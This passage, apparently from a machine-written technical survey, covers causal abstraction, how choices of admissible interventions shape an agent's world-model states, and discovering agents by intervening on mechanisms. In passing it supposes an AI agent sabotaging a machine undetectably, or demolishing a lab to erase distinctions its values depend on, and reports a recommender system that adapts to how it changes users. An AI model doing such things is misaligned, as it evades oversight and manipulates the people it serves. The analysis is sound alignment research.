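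Forty percent of patients get treatment a, and 35 percent of those recover, so 14 percent of all patients both get a and recover. We don't know how the other 60 percent would have fared under a, so its recovery rate under intervention could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.74. The range is 0.26 to 0.86 for b and 0.14 to 0.94 for c. These ranges overlap so much that the records are consistent with every way of merging the three treatments.

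Suppose an agent wants to reward doctors for the recoveries they bring about. If it relies on observed recovery rates, it will reward those who prescribe b over those who prescribe a, though neither group does more good. It needs experiments to correct this, but the theorem reduces how many. If the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, one experiment on one member of each observational group is enough. For the images with bars, this takes four experiments instead of one for every possible image.

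Even when the two partitions are identical, the rates can be wrong. Chalupka and colleagues note that when there are only two inputs, both partitions usually separate them, but the observed rates still mix the input's effect with the hidden factor's. The hypothetical drug that looked helpful but increased deaths on average is an example.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle who led

Let Ann's vote be the input and Ben's the outcome. Their votes always match, so the observational partition separates Ann's two possible votes. If Ben copies Ann, the causal partition separates them too. If both follow a third person, the causal partition merges them, because forcing Ann's vote has no effect on Ben's. In both cases, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. The theorem compares inputs within a single causal model, so it does not settle which of these two models is true.

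The theorem also doesn't imply that predictive states keep every distinction an experimenter could find by intervening later, as the three promises on Monday night show. Let the promise be the input and the pair of votes on Tuesday the outcome. Every promise leads to the same distribution of votes, even when an experimenter sets the promise, so both partitions put all three promises in one group. Forcing votes after the promise is made would distinguish the promises, but the causal partition depends only on the effects of setting the input.

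### When the exceptions matter

An observational partition cannot classify inputs that never occur. If doctors never give treatment c, the records contain no recovery rate for it, just as the records in the brake example contained nothing about the disconnected brake because the operator never pulled the lever. An agent's own records often have such gaps, because the agent stops trying other actions once it settles on the one it thinks best.

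Near-cancellation is common, even though exact cancellation has measure zero. Suppose the chance of recovery under c is 0.36 + 0.6H, so that its observed rate is 0.66 against 0.65 for b. Detecting this difference reliably, by the usual standards of a clinical trial, would take records of about 35,000 patients on each treatment. If b and c were assigned at random, the rates would be 0.5 and 0.66, and about 150 patients on each would be enough.

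Some systems are designed to cancel effects. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by making the furnace burn more fuel on cold days. Someone who records only fuel use and room temperature finds the same temperature at every level of fuel use and so treats all the levels as equivalent, although burning more fuel on any given day would warm the room. Chalupka and colleagues see a close connection between their theorem and the assumption of faithfulness, under which variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. A thermostat violates that assumption. Richens and Everitt (2024) make a related point in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Many methods for learning causal structure from data assume that a system's mechanisms are independent of one another, and Richens and Everitt say this is equivalent to assuming that no agents helped to produce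 the data.

An agent can also create a cancellation to hide something. In the original hospital, the observed rates for b and c are 0.65 and 0.70. If the manufacturer of b persuades doctors to give it to 12 percent of severe patients instead of 20 percent, and to give the rest treatment a, five sixths of the patients on b will have mild illness. The observed rate for b then rises to 0.70 and the records no longer separate it from c, although its rate under intervention is still 0.5. A set of measure zero is negligible if the numbers come from a smooth random draw, but here someone chose them. Values about responsibility apply mainly to agents, who can have reasons to hide what they did, so these values are more exposed to the exceptions than one would expect from the theorem.

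### Grouping by utility instead of effect

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that even a correct causal partition can make the wrong distinctions. In their invented figures, making someone smoke Marlboros gives a 0.026 chance of death before 50, and making them smoke another brand gives 0.024. The causal partition separates the brands because of such small differences. Chalupka's method also merges two outcomes if they are equally likely under every intervention. In the example, dying before 50 is as likely as living past 90 whatever the person smokes, so the method treats them as one outcome.

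Kinney and Watson propose using the agent's utility function instead. Two outcomes merge only if the agent values them equally under every intervention, so early death and long life stay separate. Two interventions merge if both achieve the highest possible expected utility, or if neither does. For the agent in their example, not smoking has the highest expected utility, about 1,947, so smoking Marlboros (1,772) and smoking other brands (1,729) merge.

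Their complaint about outcomes is a serious one for value translation, since a coincidence in the probabilities should never make an agent lose the difference between dying young and dying old. Their remedy is harder to use because it needs a utility function over the new model's causes and outcomes, which is what the agent is trying to find. It also discards the ranking of everything below the best option. If the agent later finds that not smoking is impossible, the merged state no longer records which kind of cigarette the agent prefers.

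They anticipate the objection that their method only repeats what the agent already cares about, and reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. Chalupka accepts a milder version of this. He thinks that high-level variables depend on the task and that no set of them is uniquely true. His causal partition is unique only for a given choice of the outcome T, much as predictive states are unique only for a given choice of what to observe.

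### When prediction and causation coincide

Prediction can guide an observer to causes if the observer sees everything relevant. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) study when a coarse description of a system works independently of the details beneath it, as a computer program does, in *Software in the natural world*. For example, the result of adding two numbers depends on the numbers, not on the electrons in the machine.

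Let X be a detailed process and Z a coarse summary of it. Z is informationally closed if the details don't help to predict its future:

I[past of Z; future of Z] = I[past of X; future of Z].

The definition of causal closure groups histories by their forecasts of Z's future, once for coarse histories and once for detailed ones. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference in the details that matters for Z's future is already visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

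Both definitions rely on forecasts, so the theorem doesn't let us infer the effects of interventions from observations. Rosas and colleagues say that causal closure supports counterfactual claims only if the observer sees the whole detailed process, or equivalently, if the conditional probabilities that describe it still hold under intervention. Otherwise, they interpret "causal" as the economist Clive Granger did, with a cause being something that improves predictions.

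Suppose Ann votes every morning and Ben every evening, and both follow a third person whom nobody records. The detailed record, X, also includes the random colour of each ballot paper, which Z leaves out. The colours don't help predict any vote, so Z is informationally closed and therefore, by the theorem, causally closed. This doesn't mean that Ann's vote controls Ben's, because the third person is missing from both X and Z.

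Closure also usually leaves many possible targets, because a system can be closed at many levels, from the full detailed process down to a description with one state that never changes. Pure noise also counts as closed, though it has no causal structure. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare levels by their epsilon-machines. Under this comparison, noise and the one-state description are equivalent.

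### What a robust agent must learn

The results so far concern what an observer can learn from records, while Richens and Everitt start from what an agent can do. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and gets a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. Someone changes the environment by intervening on its variables and tells the agent what has changed. The agent is robust if it still decides well without further training. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

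Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, an agent's optimal decisions under every such change determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's expected utility is slightly below the maximum, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof uses the points at which an agent switches its decision. Suppose an agent bets on Ben's vote without seeing Ann's. A tester tells the agent that she will force Ann to vote 1 with probability q, and will otherwise force Ben to vote 0. Let r be the chance that Ben votes 1 when the tester forces Ann to vote 1. Ben then votes 1 with probability qr, so the agent should switch its bet from 0 to 1 when q passes 1/(2r). If Ben copies Ann, r is 1 and the agent switches at q = 0.5. If both follow a third person, r is 0.5 and betting on 1 is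 never better. The tester can therefore learn from the bets alone whether forcing Ann's vote affects Ben's.

This result doesn't show that passive prediction is enough to learn causal distinctions. Without further assumptions, training only on data that fit several causal models can't guarantee an agent that is robust to every change. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. The theorem still gives a reason to expect that a highly capable agent's new world model will contain many of the causal distinctions its old values depend on.

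How many depends on the assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar condition to define a "robustly capable" agent, which acts optimally under every such change. Real agents may fall well short of this. The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop this assumption, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on decisions that do affect the environment.

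The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. An agent that bets on Ben's vote doesn't need to know whether Ann copies him, since her vote would then make no difference to its winnings. An optimal agent can also miss some variables that do influence its utility. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes an outcome's spread but not its average. An agent that cares only about the average can act optimally without knowing about this influence, but someone who holds people responsible for taking risks would want to keep it. The recovered model also predicts only the effects of interventions, so it can't distinguish the inert drug from the two-edged one.

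### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must learn if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

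They recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices by offering it goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Its first move shows which way it expects to be more likely to succeed. If P is the true probability of moving to a given state after a given action, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though the agent failed completely at some goals. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not learn any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are.

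The recovered model describes how the whole state responds to the agent's own actions, much as a transducer does. It contains less causal information than the model from the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues consider a state made of two variables that change at the same time, one of which influences the other. The transition probabilities almost never determine the direction of influence, and the agent can achieve all its goals without knowing that direction. If the variables are Ann's and Ben's votes, and the agent has no action that sets one vote directly, it could plan perfectly and still have no basis for deciding whose vote to discount.

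## Which interventions should count

The distinctions a target keeps depend on the set of interventions, I, in the definition of equivalence. For example, an agent that can set both Ann's and Ben's votes can find out who led. The definition works for any I, so the choice of I needs a separate justification.

### Adding interventions splits states

Let J be a set that contains every intervention in I and perhaps some others. Suppose the histories h and h′ are equivalent under J, so that

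P(future observations | h, do(i)) = P(future observations | h′, do(i))

for every i in J. Every intervention in I is also in J, so the equation holds throughout I, and h and h′ are equivalent under I too. Each J-state therefore lies inside a single I-state. Enlarging the set can divide a state, but it can never join two, so any utility function on the I-states also works on the J-states.

Suppose the police have two sealed bags after a burglary. One holds a hair that is either Ann's or a stranger's, and the other holds a glove that is either Ben's or a stranger's. There are four possible histories, and only testing the hair or the glove could ever distinguish them. If neither may be tested, all four histories give the same forecast and form one state. If only the hair may be tested, there are two states, which differ in whether the hair is Ann's. If only the glove may be tested, there are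 also two, but they differ in whether the glove is Ben's. If both may be tested, there are four.

The two targets with one test each are the same size, but neither refines the other, so targets don't form a single scale from coarse to fine. Even if the police can run either test but not both, there are still four states, because any two of the histories would give different results on at least one test.

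The set must include combinations of interventions as well as single ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cause that affects an outcome by two routes whose effects cancel exactly. For example, running a machine faster might make injuries more likely but also lower a safety guard that makes them less likely by the same amount. Changing the speed alone never changes the injury rate, but changing it while holding the guard in place does. Geneticists do something similar when they switch off a backup gene before testing the main one. Halpern's definition of actual causation also involves holding some variables fixed while changing others, so values about who caused a harm depend on these combinations.

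### A family of targets

If "do nothing" is the only intervention, the target is passive prediction. If the set includes acting on single molecules, almost any difference in their arrangement affects some response, and the target approaches a full microscopic description. Lorenz and Tull note that access to every intervention that sets variables to fixed values is enough to identify an entire causal model. But even the largest set would merge the histories that contain the lapsed promises.

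For any set of interventions I, the states are the smallest summary of the past that forecasts the response to every intervention in I. The argument is the same one that shows predictive states are minimal. "Interventionally minimal" therefore refers to a family of targets, one for each set of interventions. A target is canonical only if there is also a canonical way to choose its set.

### Five rules for choosing the set

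| Interventions that count | Is the set canonical? | Is the rule circular? | Responsibility facts it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own available actions | No, it varies with the agent's body and tools | No, if the agent's choices share no hidden cause with the outcome | What the agent could bring about or find out |
| Actions open to humans | Only for a stated date and list of tools | No, under the same condition | What a human investigator could check |
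| Physically possible interventions | Only among agents who agree about physics | No, if "intervention" means any physical change | Whatever left a physical trace |
| Woodward's ideal interventions | Only among agents who agree on the variables and their causes | Yes, the definition uses causal terms | Influence between people, even where nobody could test it |
| Whatever bears on the agent's values | No, it varies with the values | Yes, it needs the values it is meant to translate | Those the agent already cares about, if some response reveals them |

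The first rule, which gives the transducer, is the easiest to apply, but it lets an agent change its target by changing its abilities. Suppose the agent can test the hair in only one laboratory. If it demolishes the laboratory, the histories in which Ann was and wasn't at the burglary merge, and the agent can no longer prefer to punish her only if she was there.

Using human actions as the interventions gives agents with different bodies the same target. This suits values about people, because people's practices of blame developed around what others could discover. It works less well for an agent with greater powers. If the agent could sabotage a machine in a way no human could detect or reproduce, its target might not distinguish histories in which it sabotaged the machine from those in which it didn't.

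Physical possibility doesn't depend on anyone's tools. But agents often replace their world models because they have learned new physics, which also changes their views about what is possible. A set of interventions defined by physical possibility would therefore be least stable when the agent needed it for translation.

Woodward's ideal interventions come closest to what people mean when they ask whether Ann influenced Ben. Their definition is circular because it relies on causal notions. This does little harm to a researcher who already has some causal knowledge, but it matters when agents with different world models need a shared target. Suppose someone changes Ann's vote by sending her a radio message. If Ben can hear the message, this isn't an ideal intervention on her vote, because the message may affect his vote other than through hers. Two agents who disagree about whether Ben has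 a radio will therefore disagree about whether the action counts as an ideal intervention.

They also have to agree on whether an ideal intervention must be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses pairs of entangled particles, whose spins obey a conservation law even when far apart. If an intervention is just an imagined change to one spin, the law seems to make that spin a cause of the other. But physicists have proved that nobody can use one particle to send a signal to the other. Someone who counts only possible interventions can therefore deny that either spin causes the other.

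These rules also leave open whether to count interventions on mechanisms, such as swapping the buttons on Ben's voting machine.

### Keeping control over what matters

The last rule in the table has a mathematical version. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, compress a detailed variable X into a summary T that keeps control over a chosen outcome Y. They look for the summary that minimises

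I[X; T] − β I_c(Y | do(T)).

The first term is the information T keeps about X. The second, I_c, is the average number of bits by which setting T reduces uncertainty about Y. The number β determines how much detail is worth keeping for control.

They tested the method on simulated mice with possible mutations at four positions in a gene. The first two each raise body mass a little and together raise it a lot. The third partly protects against that combination. The fourth has no effect, but it is correlated with mass because a mouse's strain affects both its mass and some of its mutations. The program received the records, including each mouse's strain, but not the simulation's equations. When it gave all the weight to control, it found the correct four-valued summary in 95 percent of runs. The ordinary information bottleneck, which keeps predictive information instead, failed in the tests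 with this kind of confounding.

With full control and the right number of values, the summary is the same as Chalupka's causal partition. But someone has to choose Y. If Y is whether a person died, the summary merges poisoning by Ann with poisoning by Ben whenever the two are equally deadly. To distinguish them, Y must include who did the poisoning, and the agent must already be able to describe that in its new model. Kinney and Watson face the same difficulty when they group interventions by utility.

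Counting bits can also give the wrong priorities. Suppose one choice raises the chance of a death from 0 to 1 in 1,000, and another determines whether a wall is blue or green. If both options are equally likely in each case, the first choice provides about 0.0005 bits of control and the second provides 1 bit. A method that saves space by dropping the effects with the fewest bits would drop the risk of death before the color of the wall.

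### Setting total cholesterol

A rule for choosing interventions is incomplete if the interventions are ambiguous. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol, the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL. In their invented figures, each kind is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one is high. If someone sets the total to medium by making HDL high and LDL low, the chance of heart disease is 0.1. If they make HDL low and LDL high, the chance is 0.8. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could lower or raise a patient's risk.

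"Set the total to medium" therefore has no definite effect until someone says how to split it. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer would be to give both figures, to put probabilities on the two methods, or to say "can't tell". A randomised trial would give a single figure without showing that it depended on which drug the researchers had used.

Assigning probabilities to the methods makes the effect definite, but the effect then depends on which probabilities are chosen. Simoes and colleagues treat all the detailed interventions as equally likely by default. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) instead uses the proportions in which the details naturally occur, as Xia and Bareinboim did within each insurance company. In the cholesterol example, setting the total to medium gives a 0.45 chance of heart disease under equal weights, which looks slightly protective,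 and 0.61 under natural proportions, which looks harmful.

Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that both methods give the same 0.3 chance of heart disease, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on the heart. But HDL also causes another disease, whose risk is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. An agent that cares only about heart disease can use the total, but one that also cares about the other disease needs to know the split between HDL and LDL. An agent also needs the split to judge whether a doctor who set a patient's total to medium protected or endangered her.

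### Did the experimenter really intervene?

The same uncertainty can affect any variable, because an intervention is an operation on a model and an action happens in the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this uncertainty can protect a model from refutation. In the paper's opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. She accepts his action as the right intervention only when the results match her prediction.

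Suppose someone falsely believes that Ben copies Ann. If an experimenter forces Ann to vote 1 and Ben votes 0, they can say that the experimenter must have interfered with Ben too. Under Sofia's standard, every model that fits the passive data survives every experiment, so the three models of the matching votes would be equally good again.

Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that seem reasonable for matching actions to interventions:

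- An action that has exactly the effects of some intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are in the set.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any matching that meets all four requirements is the same as Sofia's, at least for actions that change something. An agent that wants experiments to be able to refute its model has to give up one of these requirements.

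One alternative is to count only the simplest action that achieves the change, but simplicity can be measured in more than one way. In one example, a person stands between three squares on the left and three on the right. The nearest left square has a penalty and the other two have rewards. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a left square at random, going left brings a reward two thirds of the time. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, going left always brings the penalty.

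### Starting from elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia's *Phenomenological Causality* tries to avoid the circle by starting with a list of elementary actions, without first saying which variables they intervene on. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes that relation.

For example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, but speed still depends on starting position in the same way. Moving the barriers changes that dependence without affecting where the ball starts. By this definition, position causes speed. To get the opposite result, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers by exactly matching amounts.

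The causal direction can depend on which interventions are on the list. In another of their examples, a player may swap a red ball in an urn for a blue one or the reverse, and may also add or remove red balls. Swaps change both counts, while adding or removing red balls changes only the red count. The number of blue balls is therefore the cause and the number of red balls is the effect. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse.

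This can affect judgments about groups. Suppose two parties each have one member on each of two committees. On the first committee, the second party's member copies the first party's, and on the second committee the reverse happens. A lobbyist who can influence votes only on the first committee will find that the first party leads the second. One who can influence votes only on the second will find the opposite. Both are right about the members, but we can't say which party led until we specify which actions count.

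The definition isn't circular, because it picks the actions without using the word "intervention". But two agents with different lists of actions can reach opposite conclusions about who led, so a canonical target would have to include the list.

### When the set is uncertain

Recent work on causal abstraction mostly takes the set of admissible interventions as given. Saulus and colleagues discover the coarse model from data, but their definitions start from such a set. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, restrict the set to interventions that are "semantically meaningful or practically implementable" and leave the user to decide which those are.

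An exact transformation needs to hold under only one distribution of background conditions. To allow for uncertainty about those conditions, Felekis and colleagues look for a map that works as well as possible in the worst case among all distributions close to the one in the data. In their experiments, the map also held up better than those from other methods when some interventions in the detailed model were matched to the wrong ones in the coarse model.

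The method takes the worst case over background conditions but averages over interventions. For values about responsibility, that average could hide a serious mistake. If testing the hair is one of 100 equally weighted interventions, and the map gets that test completely wrong but all the others right, the average error is only 1 percent of the maximum, even though the agent couldn't tell whether Ann was at the burglary.

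Given the splitting result, an agent unsure whether to use I or J can hedge by using every intervention in either set. Two histories are then equivalent only if they are equivalent under both, so the agent keeps every distinction that either set would have kept. But this makes the target larger, so agents have to agree on more forecasts and assign values to more states. An agent that hedged against every possible set would end up close to the microscopic description.

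### When someone invents a new test

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same blood group, and one of them left a bloodstain at a crime scene. Before anyone invents DNA profiling, no available test can show whose blood it is. If there is no other evidence, a target based on the actions open to humans treats the history in which Ann left the stain and the one in which Ben did as the same. After the invention, it treats them as different, although nothing about the crime or the stain has changed. If the target is instead based on every physically possible intervention, the two histories were distinct all along, and the invention only lets people find out which one occurred.

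Whether the split corrects the agent's values or changes them depends on what the agent cared about before. Suppose it values convicting a guilty person at 10 and an innocent one at −50, and thinks Ann and Ben equally likely to be guilty. Before profiling, convicting Ann is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20,

so the agent lets her go. Afterwards, convicting her is worth 10 if the blood is hers and −50 if it is Ben's. The agent's values are the same as before. It always cared who was guilty, and the old target had no room for the distinction.

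But the agent can make this correction only if it kept its original utility function. If it translated its values into the old target and discarded everything else, it has only the −20. Values of 10 and −50 for the two new states would fit that figure, but so would −20 for both.

In other cases the agent had no earlier view to recover. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that a quantity and a perfect measurement of it differ only once some action can change one without the other. Suppose an agent's model has a single state for "the room is warm" and "the thermometer reads warm", and the agent gives that state a utility of 1. Then someone discovers that holding a match to the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. The agent has to decide which of the two it valued. Most people would choose the warm room, but the old utility function gives no reason to prefer it. Similarly,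 an agent that never considered forgery might have one state for "Ben agreed" and "Ben's signature is on the page".

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the agent would have acted on the answer before the test existed. If it would have released Ann on the word of a reliable witness, it already cared whose blood it was. If its old model couldn't represent the question, any answer it gives now adds something to its values.

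An agent can also correct a value that was only a means to something else. In a version of the cholesterol example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a score for heart disease rises by half a point for each point of total cholesterol. This holds as long as every available treatment changes LDL and HDL by equal amounts. A new drug that raises only LDL would add 2 points to the score for each point it adds to total cholesterol, and one that raises only HDL would subtract 1. An agent that rewarded doctors for lowering total cholesterol should then change its rule. If it remembers that its goal was to prevent heart disease, it can work out the new rule without changing that goal.

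The agent can also lose abilities, as it did when it demolished its laboratory. To avoid losing distinctions as a result, it could keep in its set every intervention it has ever been able to make, and ask how the evidence would respond if the laboratory were still there. The set would then only grow, so by the splitting result, states that had been separated would not merge.

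## Finding agents by intervening on mechanisms

Swapping the buttons on Ben's voting machine and putting up a notice would show whether he is a person or a relay. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a general procedure. It starts from a causal model with no decision-makers marked and identifies which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

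"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

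### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

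The second term covers the cases where it slips left and the cheese is there. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which represents how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the position is the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Mechanisms can affect one another. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also uses mechanism variables to show how players' decision rules depend on each other and on the rest of the game.

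| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Moving the cheese to the left reverses the best choice, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about either change will switch. A smaller change, such as lowering the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, doesn't change the best choice, so it can't show whether the mouse would adapt.

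### Varying one thing at a time

The procedure first finds which variables affect which. For each pair of variables, V and W, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does under any setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The mouse example has six variables, so there are thirty pairs to check, counting each direction separately. The checks produce arrows from the ice and from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule, but no arrow back, because forcing the mouse to prefer left doesn't move the cheese.

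An arrow into a decision rule isn't enough to show that something acts for a reason. Suppose the engineer who swaps the buttons on the voting machine jolts the relay, and it starts pressing the other one. The relay's behaviour then depends on the wiring, but only by accident. Kenton and colleagues therefore label some arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

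- V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything further on. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything. This shows that the response was for the sake of its consequences.

The jolted relay fails the second condition because it would change in the same way even if its buttons weren't connected to anything. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the first, because the rule would no longer depend on the ice if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The arrow from the cheese's location meets both conditions.

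The last step uses the labels to identify decisions, utilities and agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

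The same test can show what a person wanted. Suppose Ben votes yes by pressing a button, and the motion passes. He may have wanted it to pass, or just wanted a yes vote on his record. To find out which, we could tell him that a coin toss will decide the motion regardless of the votes, and then swap the yes and no buttons. If he still takes care to press the one that records a yes, he values the record for itself. If he no longer bothers, his vote was a means to something else.

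### When the procedure is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, and at least one of its decisions affects its own utility.
2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, including after any change to a mechanism.
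3. When two decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it doesn't switch for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Two further theorems cover translation between a diagram with mechanisms and an ordinary game diagram. Under the same assumptions, translating a game diagram into one with mechanisms and back returns the original. Recovering a diagram with mechanisms after translating it into a game diagram and back also requires every mechanism that responds to another to have a terminal arrow pointing to it, because a game diagram can't represent any other kind of response.

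People don't always make the best choice, so the second assumption is too strong for most judgments of blame. A weaker result requires only that the model include something the agent cares about enough to act on, that some available change would alter the agent's best choice, and that the agent can respond to that change. The procedure will then find a decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

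When the first assumption fails, the procedure makes errors that matter for responsibility. If a human and a robot assistant share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If Ann and Ben voted for a harmful motion because they both wanted it to pass, the procedure could treat them as one agent and leave no way to divide the blame. Kenton and colleagues also describe a game in which one player's action affects only the other player's utility. The first player can gain only by influencing how the second decides, and the procedure classifies the first player's choice as a chance variable. Blackmail has a similar structure, since carrying out the threat hurts the victim and brings the blackmailer nothing.

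### Finding decision-makers in a new model

Accounts of blame usually assume that we already know which variables are decisions. The formula for blameworthiness, for example, compares what someone did with what else they could have done, so applying it requires specifying which variables are actions. An epsilon-transducer doesn't help identify them, because it doesn't model where its inputs come from. If an agent's new world model describes a committee as thousands of unnamed variables, intervening on mechanisms offers a way to look for decision-makers among them.

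This procedure suits values that refer to people by what they do. "Punish whoever caused the harm in order to profit from it" doesn't name anyone, so an agent could apply it to whatever decision-makers it found. A promise to reward Ann is harder to translate. If Ann and Ben play matching roles in the new model, the procedure will find two agents without showing which is Ann.

Intervening on mechanisms can also show whether a system influences people on purpose. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content and scores itself by the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If the designers fitted that model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and so the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence.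 Earlier work had judged this design safe, on the grounds that the system would gain nothing by changing the user's real opinions. The ordinary game diagram looks the same however the designers built the user model.

### What the new model must already contain

An agent would usually simulate these experiments in its new model, so the model has to predict whether an intervention would change a rule. If it contains only the fixed equation "Ben's press equals Ann's vote", swapping the buttons will leave Ben's press as it was, and the procedure will classify him as a relay even if he is a person who would adapt to the swap.

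The model must also include something Ben cares about, or at least an intermediate step toward it, and a way for him to learn of the swap. It must predict the effects of changes that may never have occurred, which a model fitted to passive records may be unable to do. It must also already have a variable for Ben's press, so in a model made of molecules, someone first has to decide which molecules make up his finger.

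The procedure starts with a model's variables and mechanisms and tests which variables behave like decisions, so it can't find agents in a model that has no causal structure. It also adds interventions on mechanisms to the set used to judge whether two histories are equivalent. These can distinguish a Monday on which Ben decided to vote in person from one on which he installed a relay.

### Thermostats and policies that no longer learn

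Levine's thermostat, which turns up an air conditioner in a cold room, isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. These policies are frozen after training and usually won't adapt to a new environment. Training in that environment would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the policy together with its training process.

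This often agrees with ordinary judgments of responsibility. If a badly designed thermostat lets the pipes freeze, people blame whoever designed or installed it. But including the creation process can also point to something that it makes no sense to blame, such as natural selection. A moth that circles a lamp doesn't adapt, but natural selection might eventually produce moths that avoid lamps. Adapting in this sense may be necessary for responsibility, but it isn't sufficient. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and calls the result "functional agency" to distinguish it from agency that involves conscious experience.

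Two papers object to judging agency from outside. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) counts Kenton and colleagues among those who model agents externally, and argues that predicting what a system does is different from explaining what inside it starts an action. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), behaviour can easily mislead observers about the processes that produce it. A relay with a stored response for every possible rewiring would pass the button test as well as Ben does. Nobody could distinguish the two by intervening on the voting machine, so an agent whose values treat them differently would need variables for what happens inside each.

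### Changes that the agent cannot notice

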